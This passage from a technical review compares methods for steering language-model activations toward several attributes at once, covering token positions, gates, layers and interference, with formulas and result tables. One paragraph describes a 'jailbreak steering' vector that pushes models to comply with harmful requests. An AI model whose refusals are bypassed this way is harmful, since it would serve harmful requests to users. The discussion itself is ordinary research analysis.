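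$$\cos(h + \alpha v,\, v) = \frac{a + \alpha}{\sqrt{(a+\alpha)^2 + B^2}}$$

Setting this equal to $s$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}\,B - a\right)$$

With $s = 0.85$, $a = 1$ and $B = 3$, the strength is about 3.84. If $a$ is 5 instead, the cosine is already 0.857, which is above $s$, so the strength is zero.

This strength is the smallest that meets the threshold, but it can still be large because the experiments used high thresholds of 0.85 and 0.9. A state at right angles to $v$ would need an added vector 1.6 or 2.1 times its length. Rescaling would then shrink the state's original content to 0.53 or 0.44 of its size. Changing one token this much apparently does little harm, perhaps because the unsteered prompt tokens still hold the question. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, accuracy on the MMLU exam rose slightly, from 65.5% to 66.8%.

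The formula for the required strength doesn't account for later tokens, although Yu and colleagues treat a small value as a sign that a position is easy to steer. A state that already points along $v$ needs little or no addition, even if no later token attends to it and steering there would have no effect.

### Why two attributes would rarely fit at one position

Yu and colleagues steer one attribute at a time and leave controlling several at once to future work. Their intuition that a smaller intervention should disturb other attributes less is plausible, but they don't measure the effect.

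Their rule would run into trouble with two attributes at the same token. If the two directions are perpendicular, the squares of a state's cosines with them can't sum to more than 1, so both cosines can reach at most 0.71. For both to reach $s$, the directions themselves need a cosine similarity of at least

$$2s^2 - 1$$

which is 0.445 for $s = 0.85$ and 0.62 for $s = 0.9$. Of the tone pairs mentioned earlier, the casual and empathetic vectors, at 0.46, would just pass the lower requirement, and the concise and expert vectors, at −0.45, would fail badly. To steer most pairs, PIXEL would have to lower its threshold or place the attributes at different tokens or layers.

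PIXEL could in principle choose different tokens, because it includes a position scan. The scan first injects the vector at the last prompt token, one layer at a time, and keeps the best layer, along with any unbroken run of neighbouring layers that also improve the score. It then tries the last prompt token and the tokens immediately before and after it, and uses the best of the three for the whole test set. The position can therefore differ between attributes, but it doesn't adapt to each input. PIXEL does adapt the strength and part of the direction. For each question, it runs another contrasting pair of prompts, removes the part of the difference that lies along the attribute's directions, and mixes the rest into the vector.

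The following MC1 scores on TruthfulQA show the effect of removing these adaptive parts.

| Version | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 28.7 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 35.2 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| No question-specific direction | 43.1 | 37.5 | 29.2 |
| Full PIXEL | 46.3 | 37.3 | 33.8 |

Adaptive strength appears to help a lot, but the comparison is uneven. For a state of length 10 at right angles to $v$, the adaptive rule adds a vector of length 16 or more, while a fixed strength of 1 may be too weak. A fairer control would fix the strength at the average of the adaptive values. The question-specific direction helped in Llama and Mistral and made almost no difference in Qwen.

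PIXEL includes no ablation that removes the position scan, so its results don't show whether choosing the position helps. It does test which tokens to build the direction from. Using the last prompt token alone lowered MC1 by 2.9 points in Mistral, 5.9 in Qwen and 14.8 in Llama, which suggests that nearby tokens hold useful information that the last one lacks. These figures seem to come from a different set-up from the main results, because in Mistral even the last-token version scored higher on MC2 (52.1) than full PIXEL does in the main table (50.65).

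PIXEL's comparison scores also look closely related to those of Jiang and colleagues, with whose paper PIXEL shares two authors, Di Wang and Lijie Hu. On MC2 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the unsteered model and four rival methods each score exactly 0.60 points lower in PIXEL's table than in Jiang and colleagues', with identical standard deviations. Separate runs are very unlikely to produce the same shift five times. PIXEL's text also reports a 42% MC1 gain in Qwen, based on an unsteered score of 26.38 that matches Jiang and colleagues' table. PIXEL's own table lists 27.65, which would make the gain about 35%.

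### Where prompting changes the hidden states

Heyman and Vandeputte take instructions in the prompt as their model for steering. They have a model write an answer under an instruction, such as one that encourages sycophancy, and then feed it the same answer again without the instruction. Subtracting the hidden states at each answer token shows how the instruction changed that token:

$$\Delta_i = h_i(\text{with instruction}) - h_i(\text{without})$$

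The length of these differences varied greatly between tokens, so prompting does not amount to adding one vector at one strength throughout. In the sycophancy examples from Llama-3.2-3B, the largest changes tended to fall at markers between sentences and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic. Many other tokens barely changed. The researchers saw similar unevenness for other traits and models. They show it in heat maps of sampled answers, so it is hard to say what share of the total change falls on a given number of tokens.

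This finding is in tension with methods that try to equalise the presence of an attribute across tokens, because prompting does not equalise it. PIXEL's threshold rule would also have this equalising effect if it were applied at every token.

Prompt Steering Replacement learns to imitate the uneven pattern. It keeps a single direction $v$ for the attribute but computes a strength for each token:

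$$h_i \;\rightarrow\; h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h_i + b)\; v$$

The strength in Prompt Steering Replacement, like MAT-Steer's gate, depends only on the token's own state. Unlike that gate, it can be exactly zero and has no upper limit. MAT-Steer is trained to open its gate on states that lack the desired attribute, whereas Prompt Steering Replacement is trained to steer where an instruction would have changed the state.

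For each persona trait, training starts from 100 pairs of prompts, with and without an instruction that encourages the trait. The model writes ten answers to each prompt that includes the instruction, and judge models discard those that are incoherent or don't show the trait. The method then fits $v$, $w$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error between the steered and prompted hidden states at the steered layer and all later ones. Another version maximises the probability of the prompted answer and ignores the hidden states.

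### Learned strengths against constant ones

The comparison with constant steering is fairer here than in the other two papers because Heyman and Vandeputte adjust the overall strength until the answers are as coherent as under prompting, then compare the traits. The table gives the average judge score, out of 100, for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The single-layer versions steer only the answer, while the all-layer versions also steer the question.

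| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference of means, constant | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, trained vector, constant | 55.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 |
| One layer, trained vector, strength per token | 71.2 | 76.5 | 61.5 |
| All layers, trained vectors, constant | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, trained vectors, strength per token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
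| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When only one layer was steered, setting the strength per token scored 11 to 25 points higher than using a constant strength with a vector trained in the same way. Training the vector instead of using a difference of means added 16 to 26 points. When every layer was steered, per-token strengths had almost no advantage, and in the smallest model a constant strength scored higher. Steering the question tokens as well made little difference to the single-layer methods.

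This may be because the effect of a constant addition becomes uneven in later layers. The researchers measured how far each method's changes to the states were from those made by prompting. Single-layer steering was further from prompting than no steering at the layer where it acted, but it came closer in later layers. With constant steering, the vector was added equally across tokens at layer 16, yet by layer 26 the changes had begun to show the uneven pattern of prompting. The model seems to redistribute the effect towards the tokens where it matters. Experimenters who want an attribute to act at certain tokens may therefore not need to choose them precisely, but they can't assume that the effect will stay where they added the vector.

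Per-token strengths had their clearest advantage on format instructions, such as writing in JSON, adding a title or putting the whole answer in quotation marks. In four models, constant single-layer steering trained on answer probabilities produced the right format in 11% to 19% of cases, compared with 7% to 12% without steering. Per-token strengths raised this to between 55% and 66%, but lowered coherence by 1 to 5 points. This makes sense, because putting an answer in quotation marks requires steering at its beginning and end, while constant steering would encourage quotation marks everywhere. But the researchers fixed the overall strength at 1 for both versions here, so some of the gap may reflect a poorly chosen constant. With all layers steered, the constant version reached 37% to 69%, and in Mistral-7B it beat per-token strengths by 8 points.

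On AxBench, which covers a much wider range of concepts, the benefit of per-token strengths depended on the model and the training objective. In Gemma-2-2B, with one layer steered, they raised the score from 0.504 to 0.618 when training maximised answer probability. In Gemma-2-9B, the best single-layer versions scored almost the same, with 0.903 for constant steering and 0.900 for per-token strengths.

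Heyman and Vandeputte steer only one attribute at a time, so their results show that strength should vary between tokens, but not that it should vary differently for different attributes. If instructions to be polite and to be concise both act mainly at the starts of sentences, learned strengths would concentrate the two vectors at the same tokens and could make interference there worse than under uniform steering. An easy way to check with their method, before steering anything, is to compute $\Delta_i$ for two instructions on the same answers and see whether their largest changes fall at the same tokens.

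## Choosing which generated tokens to steer

A method can also choose positions while the model is writing, steering a token only if the text so far seems to need it. It could then steer two attributes at different points in the same answer.

*Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) presented an early version of this idea. Its method steers at every generation step but recalculates the strength for each attribute each time. It compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without steering, and steers more strongly where they differ more. For example, if the attribute is writing in Italian, the unsteered model would probably continue in Italian after a few Italian words, so the two sets of probabilities agree and the strength falls. Another attribute might need steering for much longer.

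The paper found that the best settings depend on the attribute. Adjusting the steering strength during generation kept attributes well expressed while limiting the damage to fluency, including when the method steered several attributes at once. But this adjustment changes the total amount of steering as well as its timing, so a good result doesn't show that the timing was responsible.

### A fixed budget of steered tokens

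Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, try to isolate the choice of tokens. They keep the direction, layer and strength fixed and let a gate decide only whether to steer each token:

$$h_t \;\rightarrow\; h_t + m_t\,\alpha\,v, \qquad m_t \in \{0, 1\}$$

Every gate has the same budget $p$, the fraction of generated tokens it may steer. With a budget of 0.2 and a 100-token answer, each gate steers about 20 tokens, and the gates differ in which 20 they steer.

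The direction $v$ comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few "features", each with its own direction. The researchers add the directions of the ten features whose activity rises most from neutral text to text with the attribute. They steer Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B at one middle layer, using versions not trained to follow instructions. The models continue toxic prompts when the aim is to reduce toxicity, and neutral prompts when the aim is to express fear or sadness. Separate classifiers score the continuations.

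The simpler of the paper's two gates is memoryless. It measures how far the current state already points in the desired direction $u$, which is $v$ for fear and sadness and $-v$ for reducing toxicity. It steers the token if this alignment is low enough:

$$m_t = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad h_t \cdot u \le \tau$$

The researchers set the threshold $\tau$ so that the gate uses its full budget. Like MAT-Steer's learned gates, this gate mainly steers states that lack the attribute, but it needs no training beyond finding $v$ and $\tau$.

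### Adding a memory

A memoryless gate treats a single badly aligned token the same way whether the surrounding text is on target or has been drifting for a whole sentence. The second gate is trajectory-aware, meaning that it also keeps track of recent tokens. It first converts alignment to standard deviations above or below its usual level, written $\hat s_t$, and computes the shortfall $e_t$ from a target of 0.75. It then updates a running average of past shortfalls and uses both to set the probability of steering:

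$$e_t = 0.75 - \hat s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = 0.8\,\bar e_{t-1} + 0.2\,e_t$$

$$p_t = p_0 + e_t + 0.2\,\bar e_t \quad\text{(cut off at 0 and 1)}$$

The average covers roughly the last five tokens, and the researchers adjust $p_0$ to meet the budget.

Suppose $p_0$ is −0.4 and the current shortfall is 1. If the earlier tokens had no shortfall, $\bar e_t$ is 0.2 and the probability of steering is 0.64. If they all had a shortfall of 1, $\bar e_t$ is 1 and the probability is 0.80. The earlier tokens therefore make some difference, but the current token matters much more. If the earlier tokens had no shortfall, raising the current shortfall from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0 to 0.64.

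A gate that reacts to the effects of its own steering could overcorrect and swing back and forth. To study this, the researchers assume that alignment follows a simple linear rule:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \phi\,\hat s_t + (1-\phi)\,b + g\,m_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $\phi$ is how much alignment carries over to the next token, $b$ is the unsteered level of alignment, and $g$ is the effect of steering one token. They prove that the feedback is stable under certain conditions, which for the settings above reduce to $g \le \phi$.

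The same model gives no reason to expect a better average result from either gate. A steered token adds $g$ to the next token's alignment, $\phi g$ to the one after, and so on, for a total of $g/(1-\phi)$. Except near the end of the text, this total is the same whichever token the gate picks. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tokens can matter only if steering has more effect at some tokens than at others. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

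### Results at equal budgets

Both gates shifted the text further towards the target than any other gate with the same budget, for all three attributes in both models. Their lead was largest at the smallest budgets, where they shifted the text two to three times as far as a gate that picks tokens at random. The lead shrank as the budget grew, since any two gates that steer most of the tokens will mostly steer the same ones. The trajectory-aware gate did best at small budgets. For fear and sadness, it reached 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token while steering about half of them.

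The comparison also included two gates that steer where the model is uncertain about the next word. At small budgets, they did no better than choosing tokens at random. The uncertainty signal is the same whichever attribute is being steered, so this result is some of the best evidence so far that a useful rule has to depend on the attribute.

An ablation on toxicity in Gemma isolates the contribution of memory. All versions had a budget of 0.5 and generated up to 64 tokens. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so lower values usually mean better fluency.

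| Gate | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.4 |
| Random | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Recent average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current token only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from looking at the current token. Adding memory increased the reduction by another 0.03, but results varied by about 0.02 between the three random seeds, so memory may help, but its benefit is not well established.

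The same strength can also have opposite effects on different tokens. After adding the vector, the method rescales the state to its original length and then restricts its component along $v$ to between 0 and 40. For toxicity in Gemma, the strength is −35. Ignoring the rescaling, a state with a toxic component of 20 would go to −15, which the limit raises to 0, so steering removes 20 units of toxicity. A state with a component of −5 would go to −40, which the limit also raises to 0, so steering makes that state slightly more toxic than before.

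Unlike random choice, the informed gates mostly avoid this problem because they select states with a large toxic component. Part of their advantage on toxicity may therefore come from picking tokens where the intervention works as intended, rather than tokens with more influence on the rest of the text. For fear and sadness, the upper limit has a similar but milder effect, since it weakens steering at tokens that are already well aligned. Running the same gates without the limits would show how much this matters.

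### Fluency on ordinary instructions

Eshraghi and colleagues also tested the steered models on instructions from AlpacaEval. Each cell below lists perplexity at target budgets of 20%, 50% and 80% of tokens.

| Model and attribute | Random | Memoryless | Trajectory-aware | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, less toxicity | 25.6 / 30.2 / 39.9 | 23.1 / 24.5 / 27.8 | 22.8 / 23.9 / 26.5 | 41.2 |
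| Gemma, fear | 27.4 / 33.1 / 44.8 | 24.3 / 27.1 / 32.4 | 23.6 / 25.4 / 29.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama, less toxicity | 23.6 / 27.8 / 35.8 | 21.6 / 22.8 / 25.7 | 21.3 / 22.3 / 24.6 | 36.9 |
| Llama, sadness | 24.9 / 30.2 / 38.1 | 22.3 / 24.6 / 29.0 | 21.9 / 23.6 / 27.4 | 40.3 |

Unsteered perplexity was 23.0 in Gemma and 21.4 in Llama. At the largest budget, steering randomly chosen tokens raised perplexity nearly as much as steering every token, while the trajectory-aware gate raised it much less. At face value, steering the fifth of tokens that this gate skips accounts for about four fifths of the perplexity increase from full toxicity steering in Gemma.

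That seems like a lot, and the gates may not have steered equal numbers of tokens here. The researchers calibrated each gate on prompts from its own task, and they report realised fractions, all within 0.04 of the target, only for those tasks. Ordinary instructions probably produce less toxic states than prompts chosen for their toxicity, so a toxicity gate would open less often, while random choice would still steer its full share of tokens. This explanation fits fear and sadness less well, because their calibration prompts were neutral too. In the toxicity ablation, which used the task's own prompts, informed gates also gave better fluency, but only by 1.2 points.

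Two judge models compared the steered answers with unsteered ones. Under toxicity steering, both judges preferred the two informed gates' answers at every budget. Under fear steering, the informed gates' win rates fell from about 50% at the smallest budget to between 41% and 44% at the largest. These comparisons are weak evidence of helpfulness, because neither of the models that wrote the answers was trained to follow instructions. When asked how to become an author, for example, unsteered Gemma replied as if it were another person asking the same question.

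### Steering by coin flip

The random gate comes from an earlier paper by the same lead authors. In July 2026, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, asked how much of the effect remains when a method steers tokens without looking at them at all. It flips a weighted coin for each token:

$$h_t \;\rightarrow\; h_t + m_t\,\alpha\,v, \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } p \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

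The models, attributes and kind of steering vector are the same as in the later paper. The table shows how the effect in Gemma grew with the fraction of tokens steered. The last column is the increase in the classifier's probability of fear.

| Tokens actually steered | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
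| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Reducing toxicity required steering fewer tokens than increasing fear did. In Gemma, steering half the tokens gave 90% of the toxicity reduction obtained by steering 87% of them, but only 43% of the increase in fear. Steering 11% of tokens gave 46% of the toxicity reduction and 5% of the increase in fear. In Llama, steering half the tokens gave over 95% of the toxicity reduction from full steering, and steering 70% gave over 75% of the effect on fear and sadness. The paper's conclusion that steering a fraction of the tokens gives most of the effect therefore holds for toxicity, but it holds for fear in Gemma only if the fraction is large.

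Fluency got steadily worse as the fraction of steered tokens rose. On toxicity in Gemma, both perplexity and repetition increased with the number of steered tokens. The researchers chose the steering strength under full steering and kept it for all fractions. When they searched for the best strength at each fraction, it tended to be higher when fewer tokens were steered. Sparse steering at a higher strength could therefore do better than the table shows, but it would lose some of its fluency advantage.

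### The first 32 tokens

A variant in the same paper provides a useful test of position, though the paper doesn't present it that way. Instead of flipping a coin for each token, it flips one coin for the whole text and, with probability $p$, steers only the first 32 or 64 tokens. (The paper calls this a "leading prompt window", but the reported fractions fit a window at the start of the generated text, which was up to 128 tokens long.)

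The reported averages include the texts in which nothing was steered. Those texts contribute no effect, so dividing the average by $p$ estimates the effect in the texts that were steered. At $p = 0.9$ in Gemma, this gives:

| Tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| First 32 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| First 64 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Random 87% | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Steering the first 32 tokens reduced toxicity about as much as steering nearly all of them, but had only a third of the effect on fear. At lower values of $p$, the same calculation gives toxicity reductions of 0.20 to 0.23, so the match may be less exact than it looks here, but the contrast between toxicity and fear remains.

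One explanation is that a toxic prompt mainly makes a toxic response more likely at the start. Once the model has written a few clean sentences, they make further clean text more likely, much as an initial "Sorry" makes a refusal more likely. A neutral prompt doesn't make the model more likely to continue in a fearful tone, so fear may need repeated steering. This fits Zhu and Zhu's finding that short steering works well for some tasks, but it suggests that the right duration depends on the attribute, with steering only the beginning suiting toxicity much better than fear.

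### Random choice as a control

Any method that steers selected tokens steers fewer tokens than full steering and chooses them by some rule. Steering fewer tokens would usually improve fluency by itself, so if a method that steers 30% of tokens produces better text than full steering, its rule may not be the reason. Comparing the method with steering a random 30% at the same strength isolates the effect of the rule, because both steer the same number of tokens. *A Coin Flip Per Token* recommends random selection as a control for this reason.

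If certain tokens are relevant to an attribute, steering them should therefore work better than steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens. As with the fixed rules, each gate should also be tested at its own best strength. *Right Token, Right Time* includes the random control but uses the same strength for all gates within each model and attribute. Since sparse random steering does better at a higher strength, some of the informed gates' lead at small budgets might disappear if every gate were tuned separately.

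The two papers' conclusions are compatible. The earlier paper shows that steering every token is often unnecessary, and the later one shows that choosing tokens well helps when you steer only some of them. Their results for fear in Gemma are also consistent. Choosing tokens at random loses more than half the effect at a budget of 0.5, so a better rule could improve the result considerably.

The toxicity results are harder to reconcile. In the earlier paper, randomly steering half of Gemma's tokens reduced toxicity by 0.237, close to the largest reduction that steering achieved. In the later paper's ablation, randomly steering the same share of tokens reduced it by only 0.12, and the trajectory-aware gate reduced it by 0.24, about the same as random steering in the earlier paper. If an informed gate doubled or tripled the earlier paper's reduction from steering 11% of tokens, toxicity would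 fall by 0.24 to 0.37, which ranges from about as much as steering nearly every token to considerably more.

Several differences between the set-ups could explain this. The ablation used texts half as long, the papers used different toxicity cut-offs to select prompts and example texts, and they describe intervening at slightly different places in the network. But if such details can determine whether random choice is nearly sufficient or only half as good, how much choosing tokens well helps is quite uncertain. Both papers come from largely the same team, and no independent group has resolved the disagreement.

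### Two attributes with separate budgets

Neither paper steers two attributes together, but a simple calculation shows why random choice would be an important control there too. Suppose each attribute has its own coin, with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. The fraction of all tokens that receive both vectors is

$$p_A\,p_B$$

If the vectors for A and B are each added to 20% of tokens, chosen independently at random, only 4% of tokens receive both, and 80% of the tokens steered for A don't receive B's vector. Random choice therefore removes most of the loss from rescaling two vectors at the same token, even without knowing which tokens matter. It doesn't remove the interference that arises when later tokens attend to tokens steered for A and tokens steered for B.

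Informed gates could do better or worse than independent random gates, which would give both vectors to 4% of tokens. If fear and formality are lacking at the same tokens, two gates that open on badly aligned states will tend to open together, and more than 4% of tokens will receive both vectors. A study that claims to reduce interference by choosing positions for each attribute should compare its gates with independent random ones and report how often its gates open at the same token.

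### Interference in diffusion language models

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, do measure interference, but in diffusion language models. These models start from a sequence of masked tokens and refine all positions together over many denoising steps, rather than writing from left to right. The study covers two small models, MDLM and SEDD, and two larger ones, DREAM (7 billion parameters) and LLaDA (8 billion). It steers them towards positive sentiment, sports as the topic, and a formal or informal style.

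The attributes take shape at different times. In the deepest layer tested in MDLM, the features for topic had made half of their total change after 2% of the denoising steps, while those for sentiment took 23%. The researchers therefore steer each attribute mainly while it is forming. They divide the process into eight blocks and measure $f_b$, the share of the attribute's growth that occurs in block $b$. The strength in that block is then

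$$\alpha_b = \alpha\,\frac{f_b}{\max_{b'} f_{b'}}$$

For topic in MDLM, 71% of the growth occurs in the first block, so no later block can receive more than about 0.41 of the full steering strength.

A small calculation shows why this might help. Let $s_t$ be the effect of one unit of steering at step $t$, and suppose the damage to the text grows with the square of the strength, $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$. The most effective schedule for a given amount of damage has

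$$\alpha_t \propto \frac{s_t}{c_t}$$

If steering at two steps does equal damage at equal strength but has effects of 3 and 1, the best schedule steers the first step three times as strongly as the second. This schedule has about 12% more total effect than equal strengths would for the same total damage. As in the budget study, choosing when to steer helps only if the effect varies. The same calculation would apply to tokens.

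But the method adapts only over denoising steps. At each step, it adds the same direction at every position in the sequence. In a model that writes from left to right, choosing a step also chooses a token, because each step produces one token. This isn't true of a diffusion model, so a good schedule doesn't show which tokens are more relevant. Steering can't directly change a token that the model has already filled in, so late steering acts on fewer tokens, but the order of unmasking, not the attribute, determines which ones remain.

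### What the interference scores show

To measure interference, Zhou and colleagues take the attributes they are not steering and average how far the classifiers' scores for them move:

$$I = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{a \in N}\big|\,c_a^{\text{steered}} - c_a^{\text{unsteered}}\big|$$

Here $N$ is the set of non-target attributes and $c_a$ is the classifier's confidence in attribute $a$, in percentage points. The measure is the average cross-effect with its sign removed. The average covers two attributes when one of the three is steered, and only one when two are steered.

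The maximum interference on MDLM was 57 points with uniform steering and 33 with the adaptive schedule. According to the paper's main text, adaptive steering "consistently" produces less interference, but according to the caption of the figure with the full results, the gap narrows or reverses on the other three models. The benefit is therefore clear only on MDLM.

The scores are also hard to compare on some models because each method was scored at its own best strength. For single attributes, the two schedules had almost the same average confidence in the target in MDLM (89.5% for uniform, 89.1% for adaptive), but uniform had higher confidence in SEDD (97.7% against 89.1%) and LLaDA (95.0% against 84.8%). Weaker steering of the target should disturb other attributes less regardless of timing, which gave the adaptive schedule a separate advantage on those two models.

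Some of the cross-effects probably reflect real connections between attributes. In SEDD, uniform steering towards positive sentiment raised the classifier's confidence in formality from 57.7% to 90.0%. Zhou and colleagues note that positive sentiment and formality tend to occur together. If positive text in the training data was also more formal, a schedule can't easily separate the two.

The interference score also doesn't measure how much the effect on each attribute weakens when several are steered together, because it leaves out the attributes being steered. In the paper's MDLM results, uniform steering towards positive sentiment alone, at a strength of 5, raised confidence in that sentiment from 25.5% to 84.0%. Steering sentiment and formality together, at a strength of 4, gave only 32.3%, and adaptive timing raised this only to 37.1%. At one layer, the changes made for the two attributes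 had a cosine similarity with an absolute value of 0.73, so they were far from independent.

Rebalancing the strengths worked much better than changing the timing. When the researchers still steered uniformly but reduced the strength of the easier-to-steer attribute, confidence in positive sentiment rose to 78.4%. Formality fell only from 68.1% to 65.4%, although perplexity rose from 84.9 to 97.8. For this pair, most of the lost gain seems to have come from one vector overpowering the other, and choosing better steps did little to fix that.

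## Reducing interference without moving the intervention

Zhou and colleagues' success with rebalanced strengths suggests that some interference depends little on token position. Several methods keep the same rule for choosing tokens and change something else, such as the layer, the way of combining attributes, or the part of the hidden state they steer. If these changes remove most of the interference, choosing tokens separately for each attribute would help less.

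### Separate layers

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) compared two ways of steering five behaviours at once in Llama-2-7B-Chat. One merged the five vectors into a single vector, and the other added each vector at its own layer. The behaviours were myopia (preferring a reward today to a better one later), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. Each test question had two answers to choose from, and the score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour.

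For the merged version, the researchers summed or averaged the vectors, with or without weighting them by the strengths that had worked best individually, and added or subtracted the result at layer 15. Only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction. For the separate version, they steered each behaviour at its own layer, using layers 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as strongly as when steered alone. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less reliable, and the sycophancy vector had hardly worked even by itself.

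The paper describes the separate version as steering at "different places" in the model, meaning different layers. All five vectors were added at the last token, so the result suggests that interference can shrink even when the token position stays the same.

The comparison gives separate layers an unfair advantage because Van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 overall strengths for the separate vectors but only a few fixed weightings for the merged ones. Averaging five vectors also cuts each to a fifth of its strength. Trying the same range of strengths on the merged vector would show how much of the difference comes from using separate layers.

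There is also a reason to doubt that separate layers remove the overlap between vectors. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a vector added at layer 11 is still in the state at layer 15. If A's vector goes in first, the state after adding B's vector is

$$h + \alpha_A v_A + \Delta_A + \alpha_B v_B$$

where $h$ is the unsteered state at B's layer and $\Delta_A$ is the response of the layers in between to A's vector. Both vectors are still in the sum. The main difference is $\Delta_A$, which could help or hurt. According to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), it hurts: B's vector comes from states without $\Delta_A$, so once A is active it may no longer point towards B's attribute. Van der Weij and colleagues had expected such a problem but saw little sign of it. Subbiah and colleagues' writing traits, by contrast, still scored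 clearly lower together when each vector had its own layer.

### Adding language and behaviour vectors

Plain addition may also fail because researchers choose the wrong layers and strengths, as Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. In September 2026, they tested three attributes in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 8 to 70 billion parameters: answering in one of nine non-English languages, answering concisely, and complying with harmful requests, which they call jailbreak steering. They first searched for a good layer and strength for each attribute alone, then applied the vectors together at those settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14.

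They extracted every vector at the last prompt token. It is less clear which tokens they steered, because their intervention formula has a layer index but no token index.

Steering language and jailbreak together worked better on average than prompting for both in all four models. Steering all three attributes together also did better than prompting, but steering language and conciseness generally did worse. Steering may have done better in those two cases more because prompting did poorly than because steering did well, since both involve harmful requests, which the models often refused even when the prompt told them not to.

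These comparisons don't show how much each attribute loses in combination. Kang and colleagues plot the separate scores but don't give the numbers, and their main score is a harmonic mean of all the measures involved, which can fall when a second attribute is added even if there is no interference. Suppose language control and relevance each score 0.9 and conciseness scores 0.6, whether or not the other vector is present. The combined score is 0.9 for steering language alone but 0.77 for steering both language and conciseness.

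The conciseness score can also understate the effect of steering in some languages. It is the proportion by which steering shortens an answer, counted in tokens, and some languages need more tokens than English for the same text. Measured against an English answer of 100 tokens, an English answer of 50 tokens scores 0.5. The same answer in a language that needs 75 tokens scores 0.25, although the conciseness vector has worked just as well. Kang and colleagues mention tokenisation as a possible reason for the uneven results.

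Their main explanation is the angle between the vectors. The language and jailbreak vectors were nearly perpendicular, while the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in late layers. But the researchers added these vectors in early and middle layers, so the late-layer overlap doesn't describe the vectors they used. They treat the link between angles and success as preliminary, and the earlier examples showed that perpendicular vectors can still interfere.

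*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) made the vectors perpendicular within one layer and reports that this did not eliminate interference. It suggests that the example texts were a cause, because some written to show only warmth or only sycophancy showed elements of both. A vector computed from such texts would add some of the other attribute at any token it steers, so choosing a better position couldn't fully correct the interference.

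### Following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering*, doesn't add fixed vectors at all. It trains one small neural network to recognise all the attributes from a hidden state, then changes the state in whatever direction raises the scores of the wanted attributes. Let $z_t(h)$ be the network's score for attribute $t$, $T^+$ the attributes to strengthen and $T^-$ those to avoid. The loss and the update are

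$$L(h) = -\operatorname*{mean}_{t \in T^+} z_t(h) + \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in T^-} z_t(h), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h - \alpha\,\nabla_h L(h)$$

If the scores were linear in $h$, the gradient would be the same for every state, and K-Steering would amount to adding an average of fixed vectors. With a non-linear network, the direction depends on the state. For example, if $z_A = h_1 + \max(0, h_2)$, the gradient is (1, 1) where $h_2$ is positive, so the method raises both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The gradient is (1, 0) where $h_2$ is negative, so the method raises only $h_1$, because a small increase in $h_2$ wouldn't change $z_A$.

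The network learns from hidden states at the last token, but the method steers every token. The method therefore follows a fixed-position rule, though the direction it adds can differ from token to token. A trained network can steer any combination of the attributes it was trained on, but Ghasemi and colleagues point out that adding a new attribute requires retraining.

Oozeer and colleagues built two benchmarks for the method. ToneBank has questions that suit answers in six tones, five of which Ghasemi and colleagues used, and DebateMix covers ten styles of argument. For each combination of attributes, Oozeer and colleagues searched for the largest steering strength at which a judge model still rated the output coherent. A separate classifier estimated the probability of each attribute from the final-layer states. The table shows the average rise in the probability of the steered attributes,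 first for Contrastive Activation Addition with averaged vectors and then for K-Steering.

| Model and benchmark | One attribute | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, ToneBank | 0.11 / 0.37 | 0.13 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ToneBank | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B, ToneBank | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DebateMix | 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.04 / 0.09 |
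| Llama-3.2-3B, DebateMix | 0.02 / 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.25 | 0.08 / 0.09 |

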